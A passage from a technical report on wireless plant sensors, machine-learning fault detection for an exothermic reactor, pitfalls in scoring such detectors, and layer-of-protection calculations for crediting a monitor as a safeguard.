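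### How old a reading can be

If a sensor sends a reading every T seconds and the network loses k readings in a row, the last good reading will be (k + 1) × T seconds old, plus any network delay, when the next one arrives. The table combines this age with the battery lives given by Petersen and Aakvaag and by Nixon.

| Time between readings | Typical battery life | Age of the last reading after two losses |
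|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 to 12 months | 3 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 5 to 10 years | 48 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 5 to 10 years | 90 seconds |
| 1 hour | 5 to 10 years | 3 hours |

Suppose the example reactor runs away ten minutes after its cooling fails, about as fast as the one at T2. If the cooling fails just after a reading and the network loses the next two, the monitor receives no data for 90 seconds. If, to avoid false alarms, the monitor also requires three abnormal readings before it gives a warning, the warning comes after 150 seconds, a quarter of the time available to the operator. A three-hour gap would hardly matter for a pump that wears out over several weeks.

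Losing two readings in a row need not be rare. The Sines refinery accepts 99% reliability for ordinary monitoring. If 1% of readings went missing at random, a sensor sending one every 30 seconds would lose two in a row about every three or four days. Such a gap would seldom coincide with a cooling failure by chance, but a power cut could stop the pump and the gateway together.

Some devices can save energy by measuring often but transmitting only when the value changes by a set amount or a maximum time has passed. The saving may be small, because Emerson says the update rate affects battery life mainly through the power used by the sensor itself. Transmitting less often also reduces safety, because a silent device may have failed or may just have no change to report. On a reactor this fast, I would use a wired flow meter and keep the battery-powered sensors for slower problems.

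### Faults in the readings

The plant also has to distinguish process faults from sensor faults. These are the common sensor faults, as they might appear on the reactor's cooling-water meter.

| Fault | What the data look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is too high by the same amount, but the pattern is normal | Compare with a second meter, or read the meter when the flow is known to be zero |
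| Sensor drift | The error grows over weeks and can look like fouling | Compare with past calibrations |
| Stuck value | The line is flat and the usual small variations disappear | See whether the reading responds when the valve moves |
| Dropout | There are gaps, or the last value repeats | Check the time of the last message received |
| Clock error | Events appear in the wrong order | Compare the recorded time of a pump start with the actual time |

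The radio network's clocks are accurate to about a millisecond, because its time slots require that accuracy. Timestamp errors are more likely to arise later, for example if the historian records when a reading arrived rather than when the sensor took it.

WirelessHART devices send a status with each value, such as "good", "poor accuracy" or "bad", and can also report that a value is constant. These labels help only if they reach the model. In many installations they probably stop at the gateway or the control system, so the model receives only the number.

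Automatic gap filling can hide the fault. Suppose the flow is 50 cubic metres an hour when the cooling fails, and the next two readings are lost. Software that repeats the last value gives the model 50 for both, so the cooling appears normal. If the data historian later fills the gap with a straight line between the readings on either side, a model trained on that record could learn to use a gradual fall in flow as a sign of failure. That interpolated fall will never appear in live data, because the software cannot draw the line until the next reading arrives.

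Cleaning the data inside the sensor carries a similar risk. O'Donovan and colleagues programmed a flow sensor at Sines to replace any reading outside a calculated range with a moving average. This removed noise and slightly improved the match with the wired system. But a sudden loss of flow would also produce a reading outside the range, so the sensor might replace the first evidence of a real failure. Sending both the original and corrected values would be safer.

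The model should receive each reading's value, age and status, and it should give no result when a required reading is too old.

### How many sensors, and where

A gas detector with no faults can still miss a leak if the wind carries the gas away from it. HSE's records of leaks on North Sea platforms include many that fixed detectors missed but people noticed by sight, sound or smell. Platforms are windier than most chemical plants, but outdoor plants have the same problem.

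Engineers can estimate coverage by simulating leaks from many points under different winds and counting how many reach a detector at a high enough concentration. If 70 out of 100 leaks do, the system will miss at least 30% of leaks, even if every detector always works. It could not meet the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 that analysts usually expect of a layer of protection. Coverage will be lower if two detectors have to register the gas before the plant shuts down. Adding detectors would help much more than improving them, which is a strong argument for wireless detectors where cable is expensive.

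There is no standard number of detectors for a given area. Detectors for a heavy vapour belong low and those for hydrogen high, near the seals and joints most likely to leak. The zone drawings are a useful start because they identify those places, but they are meant for choosing equipment, and a detector in every zone would not guarantee good coverage.

On the reactor, temperature sensors at two or three heights would help find hot spots if the stirrer stops. Sensors at the jacket's inlet and outlet would measure the water's rise in temperature, which can be multiplied by its mass flow and specific heat to give the rate at which it removes heat. At 50 cubic metres an hour and a rise of 5°C, the water removes about 290 kilowatts. The sensors on the North Sea platform were accurate to 0.3°C, so a rise measured with two of them could be wrong by up to 0.6°C, which would put the heat figure out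 by 12%.

That platform's method of detecting lost flow would be harder to copy. Its pipes normally ran at 50 to 70°C, so they cooled noticeably when the oil stopped. A cooling-water inlet pipe is already close to air temperature, so a sensor clamped to it might register almost no change when the water stops. Temporary wireless sensors are a cheap way to test this before buying permanent ones.

### When a wireless device may count as a safeguard

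The main guidance is TR84.00.08, a 2017 technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA's abstract, it covers wireless sensors in protection layers outside the safety instrumented system (SIS) that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, which means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or higher. It excludes safety instrumented functions. Control Global's *Wireless IPL guidance emerging for safety, security applications* attributes the exclusion to uncertainty about the timing of measurements and messages.

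Within that limit, the system should detect stale data automatically and respond in a fail-safe way. The plant should include radio delays, including the time to detect a failure, when it calculates the layer's response time. Operators also need a plan for losing monitoring of a whole area when the network fails. Portable sensors are covered only while they are connected.

Some gateways already measure staleness. One from Pepperl+Fuchs can raise an error when a reading is, for example, three times as old as its update period, which is 90 seconds for a sensor that reports every 30. A shorter limit detects lost readings sooner but causes more false alarms. If 1% of readings went missing at random, a 90-second limit would cause about one false alarm a year per sensor, while a 60-second limit would cause one every three or four days. The reactor loses cooling only once in ten years, so even the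 90-second limit would cause about ten false alarms per sensor for each real failure.

In *When to Use Wireless in Safety Applications* (Control Global, 2014), safety engineer William Mostia warns that if a plant trips or sounds an alarm whenever a wireless signal is lost, an unreliable link will cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the alarm. He adds that a plant has little control over what happens to the signal after it leaves the antenna. His best argument in favour of wireless sensors is that they can protect places where cable is impractical and there would otherwise be no sensor.

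At least one wireless device goes beyond the limit in ISA's report. exida's *Safety Automation Equipment List* gives the GS01 gas detector a SIL 2 rating, and World Pipelines' *GasSecure achieves certificate* reports that its maker considers it suitable for shutting down a plant. Yokogawa (2017) announced a SIL 2 gas detection system that uses it. The GS01 sends its readings over ISA100.11a using a safety protocol called PROFIsafe, whose design assumes that the radio may fail in any way. Each message is protected against errors, wrong addresses and wrong order, and a timer detects late or missing messages.

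The detector also saves battery power by delaying its replies to the safety controller. The system must discover a fault within 60 seconds, and the detector waits for much of that time before answering a request. If it senses gas, it replies at once. Petersen and Aakvaag report that this keeps the time from gas to alarm under seven seconds without constant transmission.

They also compared four wired detectors with four wireless ones, where any one detector could raise the alarm. The PFD was 0.000023 for the wired set and 0.00082 for the wireless set, about 35 times worse. Nearly all the difference came from the single access point that received the radio signals, so a second access point should remove much of it. But the researchers had no measured failure rate for the access point. They assumed it failed as often as a detector's radio link, and estimated that rate from the chance of losing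 four messages in a row.

Both results also assume that the gas reaches all four detectors. If it reaches only one, the other three provide no backup, and the wired figure rises from 0.000023 to about 0.0013. A SIL 2 certificate does not cover detector placement, because it applies only to the device.

A less ambitious use is to monitor the safeguards themselves with wireless sensors. ISA notes that users typically discover failed protective devices only during occasional inspections or in a real emergency. Control Global's *Why wireless sensors benefit process safety* (2025) recommends such monitoring and adds that it can often justify longer intervals between manual tests. The monitoring is sensible, but the article offers no failure data to support the longer intervals. A sensor may show that a valve's electronics are working without showing that the valve will close, so the plant should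 keep its test interval until it has evidence about the failures that the sensor can't detect.

The reactor trip's flow meter should stay wired. A wireless low-flow alarm would also have trouble qualifying as a protection layer, because old data could use up a quarter of the ten minutes the operator has to respond. Wireless sensors are better suited to monitoring the pump's vibration, and wireless gas detectors to parts of the site that have no gas detection.

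## Training and testing a fault-detection model

Once the sensors send usable readings, engineers can train a model on them. Many methods can learn what normal operation looks like, but finding out how many faults the model would miss is much harder. A plant has few real faults to test the model on, and several common ways of scoring it overstate its performance.

### Choosing the faults

The work should start with a list of faults, which can come from the plant's HAZOP. For the example reactor, the list might look like this.

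| Fault | What should change first | Time before it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump stops | Water flow drops to zero | Minutes |
| Cooling valve sticks | The controller moves the valve but the flow stays the same | Minutes to hours |
| Stirrer stops | Temperatures at different heights drift apart | Minutes |
| Jacket fouls | The reactor needs more water for the same feed | Weeks |

A low-flow alarm will catch a stopped pump without machine learning. A learned model is more useful for faults that can leave every reading within its own limits for some time. Automatic control makes these faults harder to see. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, point out that a controller holds its target quantity steady and shifts the effect of a fault to valve positions and flows. The model therefore needs the controller's outputs as well as the temperatures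 and pressures.

Each fault also needs a detection deadline. If the reactor can run away ten minutes after the fault starts and the operator needs seven minutes to respond, a warning after the third minute counts as a miss.

### Data for every way the plant runs

The reactor runs in batches, so its normal readings change as staff fill it, feed it, hold it at temperature and empty it. The training data should cover each of these phases for each product, in summer and winter, and include start-ups after maintenance and early shutdowns. Someone who knows the process has to review the records before calling them normal, because even routine operation can be faulty, as at Texas City, where most of the recorded start-ups were bad.

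A single model trained on all these data can miss faults. Suppose the cooling water normally flows at 50 cubic metres an hour for one product and 30 for another. A model that has learned both as normal may accept a flow of 30 while the reactor is making the first product. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) addresses this by taking the product into account. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) propose a separate region of normal readings for each operating condition and a description of the normal path between them. They have so far tested their model only under fixed conditions.

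Published tests often leave out the hardest periods. Hartung and colleagues, for instance, removed start-up and shutdown from their plant data before training. A model's score on steady running is poor evidence of how it will perform during start-up, which is when the Texas City tower overflowed. If a plant has too few good start-ups to train on, the monitor should show "no result" during start-up and staff should rely on the ordinary alarms and procedures.

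### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method that is still a good first model. It learns which readings normally rise and fall together, and raises an alarm when they no longer do.

Engineers first scale each sensor's readings by subtracting the sensor's mean during normal operation and dividing by its standard deviation during normal operation. PCA then finds the direction p₁ in which the scaled readings vary most, the direction p₂ at right angles to it in which they vary most after that, and so on. The variance along each direction pᵢ is λᵢ. With 50 sensors, perhaps ten directions describe most of the plant's normal variation, and the rest mostly contain noise. Engineers keep the first k directions.

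For a new set of scaled readings z, the score tᵢ = pᵢ · z measures how far the plant has moved along direction i. Adding the kept movements together gives a reconstruction of the readings, ẑ = t₁p₁ + … + tₖpₖ. PCA raises its alarms from two statistics:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₙ − ẑₙ)²

T² is large when the plant's readings change together in a familiar pattern but by an unusual amount. The squared prediction error (SPE) is large when the readings no longer follow their usual relationship to one another.

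For example, suppose the reactor's feed averages 1,000 kg an hour with a standard deviation of 100, the cooling water averages 50 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.9. Then p₁ is (0.71, 0.71) with λ₁ = 1.9, and p₂ is (0.71, −0.71) with λ₂ = 0.1. The engineers keep only p₁. They can set the alarm limits at a T² of 10.8 and an SPE of 1.08, because if the readings follow a bell curve, one normal pair of readings in 1,000 will exceed each limit.

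| Feed (kg/h) | Water (m³/h) | Scaled readings | T² | SPE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 57.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 0 | Normal |
| 1,400 | 70 | 4, 4 | 16.8 | 0 | T² alarm |
| 1,100 | 45 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2.0 | SPE alarm |

In the last row, each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the reactor is receiving more feed and less cooling than usual, and an operator should know about that combination. The readings in the middle row may be harmless, because the plant could be running faster than it ever did in the training data. In that case, the model needs more data.

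PCA assumes straight-line relationships between sensor readings, so it can miss faults. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test in which one model monitored ten copies of a simulated plant, with a fault in only one of them. PCA missed every fault, while methods that allow curved relationships found some. The researchers attribute PCA's failure to the curved relationships in the data, but spreading one fault among ten plants' worth of readings probably also made it harder to detect. A separate model for each reactor is probably safer than one for the whole site.

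### A neural network that rebuilds its input

An autoencoder works like PCA but can learn curved relationships. For a reactor with twelve readings, a small one might compress the scaled readings z into three numbers h and then rebuild all twelve:

h = f(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and f is a curved function. Training starts with random weights. The software feeds in normal readings, calculates the average squared difference between z and ẑ, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. It repeats these steps until the error on a separate set of normal readings stops falling, because after that the network is mostly fitting noise. In service, a large error on new readings sets off the alarm.

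If f were a straight line, the best such network would do no better than PCA with three directions. A curved f helps on the reactor because the heat removed depends on the water flow multiplied by the water's temperature rise, and a straight line can't match a product over a wide range.

The middle of the network has to be narrow, because with twelve numbers there instead of three, the network could learn to copy any input, including a faulty one, and its reconstruction error would stay small. An autoencoder that checks only this error also has no equivalent of T², so it may rebuild an extreme but consistent set of readings well enough to raise no alarm. Ammar Khodja and colleagues plan to add a second check to their network by training it to keep normal data close together in the compressed space.

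### Setting the threshold

Engineers should set the alarm threshold using normal data that they used neither to train the model nor to test it. They can start with the number of false alarms that the control room will accept. A model that checks for faults every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so if 0.1% of normal readings crossed the threshold, it would raise about three false alarms a day. On a reactor that loses cooling once in ten years, that is more than 10,000 false alarms for every real failure.

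One false alarm a month would mean that one reading in 86,400 crosses the alarm threshold. To measure a rate that low, the engineers need many months of normal data, which should include the months when the plant runs worst.

If a team tries twenty thresholds on the test faults and reports the best score, it has used the answers to set the model, so the score no longer predicts how well the model will do on new faults. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) describes taking each detector's best threshold as standard in research, and tests what happens when researchers also report only the best of several runs. The test used detectors with no skill, which produced random scores. On one popular measure, a single random run came within 10% of the best real detector's score on 11% of 250 data sets, and the best of 41 random runs did so on 98%.

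A buyer should ask how many versions of the model the supplier tried and who chose the threshold. Ideally, the supplier settles on one version and one threshold before the owner hands over the test data.

### Keeping the test data separate

Models often read a window of recent data, such as the last 60 readings, to detect slow changes. If a new window starts at every reading, neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 readings. A random split then puts near-copies of training windows into the test set, and the model can score well by memorizing the training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the overlap as (L − s)/L, where L is the window length and s is the step between windows. In its example, with windows of 700 samples and a step of one, the overlap was 99.86%.

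*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a simple way to prevent any reading from appearing in both the training and test data. The method divides the record into long blocks, assigns each whole block to training or testing, and only then makes the windows.

Splitting the data into blocks doesn't solve the whole problem if the same machine appears in both the training and test sets. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, studied models that diagnose damaged bearings from vibration. A model can learn to identify a particular bearing and associate it with damage, without learning what damage looks like. In earlier studies they review, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers used stricter splits. Those studies also had fewer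 bearings left to train on, which could explain part of the fall. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings, and the model still did worse on bearings that were not in its training data. They also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which split their data rigorously.

The test data should resemble the data the model will receive in service. For the reactor, engineers could train on the first three years, set the threshold on the fourth and test on the fifth, without splitting any batch between these sets. They should also hold back some kinds of fault for the final test. An anomaly detector isn't trained on faults, but if engineers choose its settings by how well it detects a stuck valve, it may detect few other faults well.

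### Counting what the model found

Most studies score a detector by its precision, the share of flagged readings that really were faulty, and its recall, the share of faulty readings that it flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Point adjustment, a scoring rule that was the usual practice in this field for years, counts every minute of a fault as detected if the detector fires during any of them. If a detector fires in only one minute of a 100-minute fault, the rule raises its minute-by-minute recall from 1% to 100%. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

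Point adjustment is partly reasonable, since one good warning may be all an operator needs, but it also gives credit to a detector that hits a long fault by luck. A detector that fires at random in 1% of minutes will hit 63% of 100-minute faults, while raising about 14 false alarms on an ordinary day. Lyu found that random scores reach an F1 of 0.89 after adjustment.

The adjustment also does not penalize delay, so a detector that fires in the 99th minute gets full credit. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version that counts a fault as detected only if the detector flags it within a set number of steps. For the reactor, that limit should be the three-minute deadline.

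An owner does not need the F1 score. A statement such as "the model caught 17 of 20 staged cooling faults within three minutes, with two false alarms a month" is easier to use, especially if it also describes the three misses.

### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Most published scores come from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Its reactions give off heat and turn four gases into two liquid products. The simulation produces 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements, 19 composition readings that arrive every 6 to 15 minutes, and 11 valve positions and flow settings.

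The version that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used has 500 normal runs of 25 hours for training. For testing, it has 500 runs of 48 hours for each of 20 faults, with a set of readings every three minutes. The fault always starts after eight hours. Seven faults are sudden changes in feeds or temperatures, five are random variations, one is a slow change in the reaction, and two are sticking valves. The simulator's creators did not disclose the other five.

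Researchers widely regard faults 3, 9 and 15 as undetectable. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. The control system compensates for them so well that the readings hardly change, which may also mean that they do little harm in the simulation. But a sticking cooling valve on a real reactor could be serious if the plant later needs it to open fully.

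In a separate study, Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five detectors on this plant. The simplest set limits for each sensor at three standard deviations either side of its mean. The others were a form of PCA, an autoencoder, the set of linear equations described earlier, and an LSTM (a neural network that predicts the next readings from recent ones). The table gives their percentage accuracy on five of the 17 faults in the published results.

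| Fault | Sensor limits | PCA | Autoencoder | Linear equations | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water suddenly warmer | 87 | 85 | 86 | 99.7 | 99 |
| 5: condenser cooling water suddenly warmer | 41 | 16 | 66 | 99.7 | 29 |
| 11: reactor cooling water temperature varies | 72 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 72 |
| 14: reactor cooling valve sticks | 87 | 79 | 86 | 99.7 | 99 |
| 19: undisclosed | 42 | 9 | 10 | 69 | 23 |

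The linear equations did best overall, which helps plant owners because such equations need little computing power and are fairly easy to inspect. The paper's summary gives their detection rate as 80% to 100%, but the table shows only 65% to 70% for five faults. The table leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15.

The simple sensor limits beat both PCA and the autoencoder on every fault in the results except fault 5, possibly by raising more false alarms. If 53 independent sensors each have a 0.27% chance of crossing their limits, at least one will cross in about 13% of normal readings. These false alarms barely lower the accuracy score, because only the first eight hours of each 48-hour run are normal. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for each method, so readers cannot tell which methods a control room could tolerate.

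The layout of the runs makes accuracy hard to interpret in other ways too. A detector that always alarmed would be right 83% of the time, more often than the linear equations were on those five faults. A detector that never alarmed would be right 17% of the time, but PCA scored lower than that on fault 19, at 9%. Either PCA raised many alarms before the fault began, or the column measures something other than accuracy.

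F1 has the same weakness. An alarm that is always on scores 0.91 on a standard test run. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) averaged 0.896, even though it is clearly more useful because it raised few false alarms.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues also compared three classifiers for identifying which fault had occurred, with scores from 91% to 99%. The top score is surprisingly high if the 20 faults included the three that hardly affect the readings. Those three would make up 15% of the data, and a classifier that could only guess among them would be unlikely to exceed 90% overall. The classifier may be using patterns that the detectors missed, but near-copies of the training data in the test data could also explain the score.

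### The ethylene oxidation study

In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) studied a reaction closer to the one in the example reactor. Ethylene reacts with oxygen and gives off heat, and the reaction can run away if cooling fails. They found no detailed data from real accidents, so they modelled the process in a commercial simulator.

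They simulated each failure 125 times and recorded the process at intervals from 2 to 100 seconds afterwards. The main test used six failures that no single sensor measures directly, including low cooling-water pressure and a cooling-water valve stuck shut. Their method learns short if-then rules, each with a probability. They trained it on the values of 11 variables six seconds after the failure and held back a fifth of the examples for testing.

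They scored the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Test | Rules | Five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Six failures, 11 variables | 0.92 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Ten failures, 11 variables | 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Six failures, all 25 variables | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

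The rules performed best when the model had only the readings that a real plant would probably have. When every variable was available, three methods based on decision trees did better than the rules. The leads are small, and a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful, because the paper's two results for the main test setting were 0.92 and 0.93.

Waiting longer after the failure improved detection more than changing the method did. The average AUC of the rules rose from 0.81 two seconds after the failure to 0.98 after twenty. On a reactor that runs away in ten minutes, a more reliable warning is worth the extra seconds.

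One learned rule diagnoses a stuck cooling-water valve when the temperature is between 165 and 166°C. An engineer can quickly see that such a narrow range is probably specific to this simulation and would not work in a plant. A neural network could have the same flaw without anyone noticing. The test could not reveal the flaw either, because the test examples came from the same simulator with the same settings. AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the miss rate at the threshold a plant would use.

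### Results from real plants

Hartung and colleagues ran 30 detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman data and on data from a real pilot plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant distils up to five tonnes a year and has 34 sensors and actuators. The team recorded faults that happened naturally, such as clogging and operating errors, and caused others deliberately. They used three datasets: one with water, one with butanol and water, and one with a group of compounds called OME.

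| Data | Average F1 of 30 methods | Best F1 | F1 of a permanent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Butanol and water | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| OME | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Water | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The average across the three real data sets was 0.53. Hartung and colleagues attribute the fall to real conditions in the pilot plant, where faults developed gradually, controllers masked them, and sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones.

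Part of the fall in F1 probably also comes from the score itself. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a permanent alarm, calculated with the ordinary formula from the share of faulty readings in each test. That share is 83% in a standard Tennessee Eastman run but only 25% to 41% in the pilot-plant data, and the permanent alarm loses about as much F1 between the simulator and the plant as the 30 methods do. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlapping periods. Still, on the real data, most of the methods did only a little better than the permanent alarm.

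The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of data. In Hartung and colleagues' supporting tables, PCA scored 0.86 on the simulator and 0.55 on the pilot plant, while a plain autoencoder scored 0.88 and 0.56. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, held the false-alarm rate fixed and also found lower detection at a real test facility than on Tennessee Eastman, with neural networks doing worst. An owner has little reason to pay extra for a neural network until it beats PCA on data from the owner's plant.

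Pilot plants differ from production plants, but companies rarely publish their process data. Hartung and colleagues cite a review in which only 12% of the methods had been applied to real industrial data. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with laboratory and pilot-plant data. This should let outsiders check claims about at least one full-scale process, although BASF has kept some details of the process private.

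Real faults are rare, which limits what anyone can claim about a model, however good it is. Suppose a reactor lost cooling twice in twenty years and the model detects both failures in the old records. A model that misses half of all such failures would still detect both one time in four. Testing on thousands of readings from those failures doesn't help, because the readings still come from only two events. A supplier can reasonably claim that the model detects specific faults of a specific size in specific tests, but "detects 95% of faults" has no clear meaning unless the supplier lists the faults.

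### Making up for missing faults

Engineers can use a simulator to create thousands of faults for training, including some that would destroy a real reactor. Before relying on the simulator, they should check that it reproduces ordinary batches from the plant when run with realistic noise and the plant's controller settings. They should then test the model on real faults that were not in its training data, since a test on more simulated faults can't reveal an error in the simulator.

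Staff can stage some of those real faults safely, for example by filling the reactor with warm water instead of the chemicals and partly closing the cooling valve. This would test the sensors, the network and the model's response to low flow, but not its response to the heat of a reaction. In their 119 experiments on a laboratory distillation column, Arweiler and colleagues paired most of the faulty runs with a matching normal run, which is a good design because the difference between the two shows what the fault did. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) adds simulated runs to real ones.

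Another remedy is to check the sensor readings against the laws of physics, which requires no examples of faults. In normal running, the reactor's cooling water might remove 290 kilowatts, roughly the heat that the reaction gives off. If the feed stays the same but the water removes only 232 kilowatts, either the other 58 kilowatts are heating the vessel, or some of the feed has stopped reacting and is building up, and could react later. Both are dangerous. Temperature sensor errors alone could throw off the calculated heat removal by about 35 kilowatts, so the plant could detect this shortfall but not a much smaller one.

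Engineers can also build physical knowledge into a neural network, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Ammar Khodja and colleagues let their network learn which sensors in the Tennessee Eastman plant affect each other. It detected faults well but did not find all 22 links they knew to be real, so they now favour building in the links from the plant's design. Other researchers they cite found that networks with built-in links were better at identifying faults, while at least one group found that learned links did as well or better. A separate heat balance is easier to check than either kind of network.

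The last remedy is to borrow data from similar equipment. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) includes a test of this on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which can run in six production modes. Models diagnosing faults in a mode they had not trained on were right 79% of the time on average, and 67% in the worst mode. Every method of adapting the models to the new mode improved on that average. But all six modes use the same simulated equipment, whereas two real reactors usually also differ in their pipework, sensors and controller settings.

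Borrowed data probably help most when they come from many units. Vieira and colleagues found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for performance on new bearings. A company with thirty similar cooling pumps could train on 25 and test on the other five, which would fairly test how well the model will work on the next pump the company buys. This test isn't possible for a company with one reactor, which will have to rely more on the heat balance and staged faults.

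## Estimating how reliable the monitor is as a safeguard

Suppose the reactor's owner wants to test the trip every four years instead of every year, because each test stops production. A trip that is tested less often is more likely to have a hidden fault when the cooling fails. The owner proposes to offset this added risk by counting the monitor as a layer of protection. To do that, the owner needs a PFD for the whole layer, from the flow meter to whatever stops the feed, and good reason to believe that figure.

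### The most a plant can claim

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, lets a plant claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten (a PFD of 0.1) for a protection layer in the control system. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required a factor below ten. The second edition allows ten itself, according to a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis, whose president sits on a committee that works on the standard.

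The limit still applies if the monitor runs on its own server. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and industry wrote after Buncefield, applies the same factor to any instrumented protection that does not comply with IEC 61511. To claim more, the owner would have to design the monitor to the full IEC 61511 standard, as they would a trip. Myklebust and colleagues point out that a learned model inside a safety function needs extra steps that the existing standards do not cover, such as data preparation, training and checks for drift.

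According to Kenexis, the standard also allows the control system to appear at most twice in one accident sequence, including as the failure that started it. If the reactor loses cooling because a control loop stuck, the owner may count either the high-temperature alarm or a monitor warning that comes through the control system, but not both. If a pump failed instead, this rule would allow both.

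A second rule would usually still exclude either the alarm or the monitor's warning. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say that an analyst can't count the same work group twice in one sequence. (Two of them helped to invent layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which multiplies a failure's frequency by the PFD of each layer.) An alarm and a monitor warning that go to the same shift therefore reduce the calculated frequency by a factor of ten in total. In many plants the analysis already credits the alarm with that reduction, so a monitor that only warns the operator adds nothing to the calculation, even if it makes the plant safer. On this reactor the analyst may still be able to credit the monitor, because the ordinary alarm probably comes too late to count.

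### Independence, time and audit

The monitor can receive credit only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the loss of cooling. The fuel storage guidance divides an alarm layer into four parts: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the equipment the operator uses to make the plant safe. Each part must be different from those in the other layers. The reactor's trip shuts the feed valve, so an operator who responds to the monitor should stop the feed pump instead of closing the same valve.

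The operator must also have enough time to respond. Under the guidance, analysts measure this time from the warning to the point at which nobody can stop the accident, and should consider the least experienced operator. If a reactor runs away in ten minutes, a warning after three leaves seven, far short of the roughly 20 minutes in Purdue's slides. The owner can claim credit for an operator's response only if the monitor detects the problem earlier, for example from falling pressure in the water main. The calculations below assume this earlier detection.

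Finally, somebody must be able to audit the layer by checking from records that it performs as claimed. Bridges and colleagues have often seen analysts take a PFD from a published list without checking that it holds in their plant. They also insist that the PFD account for everything that could stop the layer from working, including bypasses and closed isolation valves. Most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

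A PFD of 0.1 is hard to reach when the operators and the network are counted along with the model, because HSE's usual failure rate for operators, one in ten, already accounts for all of that 0.1. Suppose the model also misses 5% of cooling failures and the network is down 1% of the time. The layer then works with a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.85, so its PFD is about 0.15. An owner who claims 0.1 therefore needs evidence that the operators fail less often than HSE's figure, as well as evidence about the model.

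### A trip and a monitor that share a sensor

Some failures of a trip stay hidden until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. If these failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the trip every T years, a failure remains hidden for half the interval on average, so

PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

Suppose the reactor's trip has 0.02 dangerous hidden failures a year. Its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.04 with tests every four years. The chance that the trip has failed grows between tests, and just before a four-yearly test it is about 8%.

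The formula also holds only if every test finds every fault. If the yearly test missed a tenth of the faults and they stayed hidden until an overhaul every 20 years, they would contribute 0.002 × 20 ÷ 2, or 0.02, and the PFD with yearly tests would be 0.029 instead of 0.01. The owner should find out what the test misses before changing how often staff do it.

Cooling fails 0.1 times a year and the relief device has a PFD of 0.01. The owner's target is no more than 0.00001 vessel ruptures a year, or one in 100,000 years. The owner claims a PFD of 0.1 for the monitor.

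| Arrangement | Chance that trip and monitor both fail | Ruptures per year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests, no monitor | 0.01 (trip alone) | 0.00001 | Just |
| Four-yearly tests, no monitor | 0.04 (trip alone) | 0.00004 | No |
| Four-yearly tests, independent monitor | 0.004 | 0.000004 | Yes |
| Four-yearly tests, shared transmitters | 0.0112 | 0.0000112 | No |

The third row multiplies 0.04 by 0.1, which is correct only if the trip and the monitor fail independently. Suppose that 20% of the trip's PFD comes from flow and temperature transmitters that the monitor also reads. If a transmitter sticks at a normal value, neither safeguard responds. The shared part of the PFD is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, and here the monitor gives no protection at all. The remaining 0.032 comes from the trip's logic and valve, and here the monitor still fails one time in ten:

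0.008 + 0.032 × 0.1 = 0.0112

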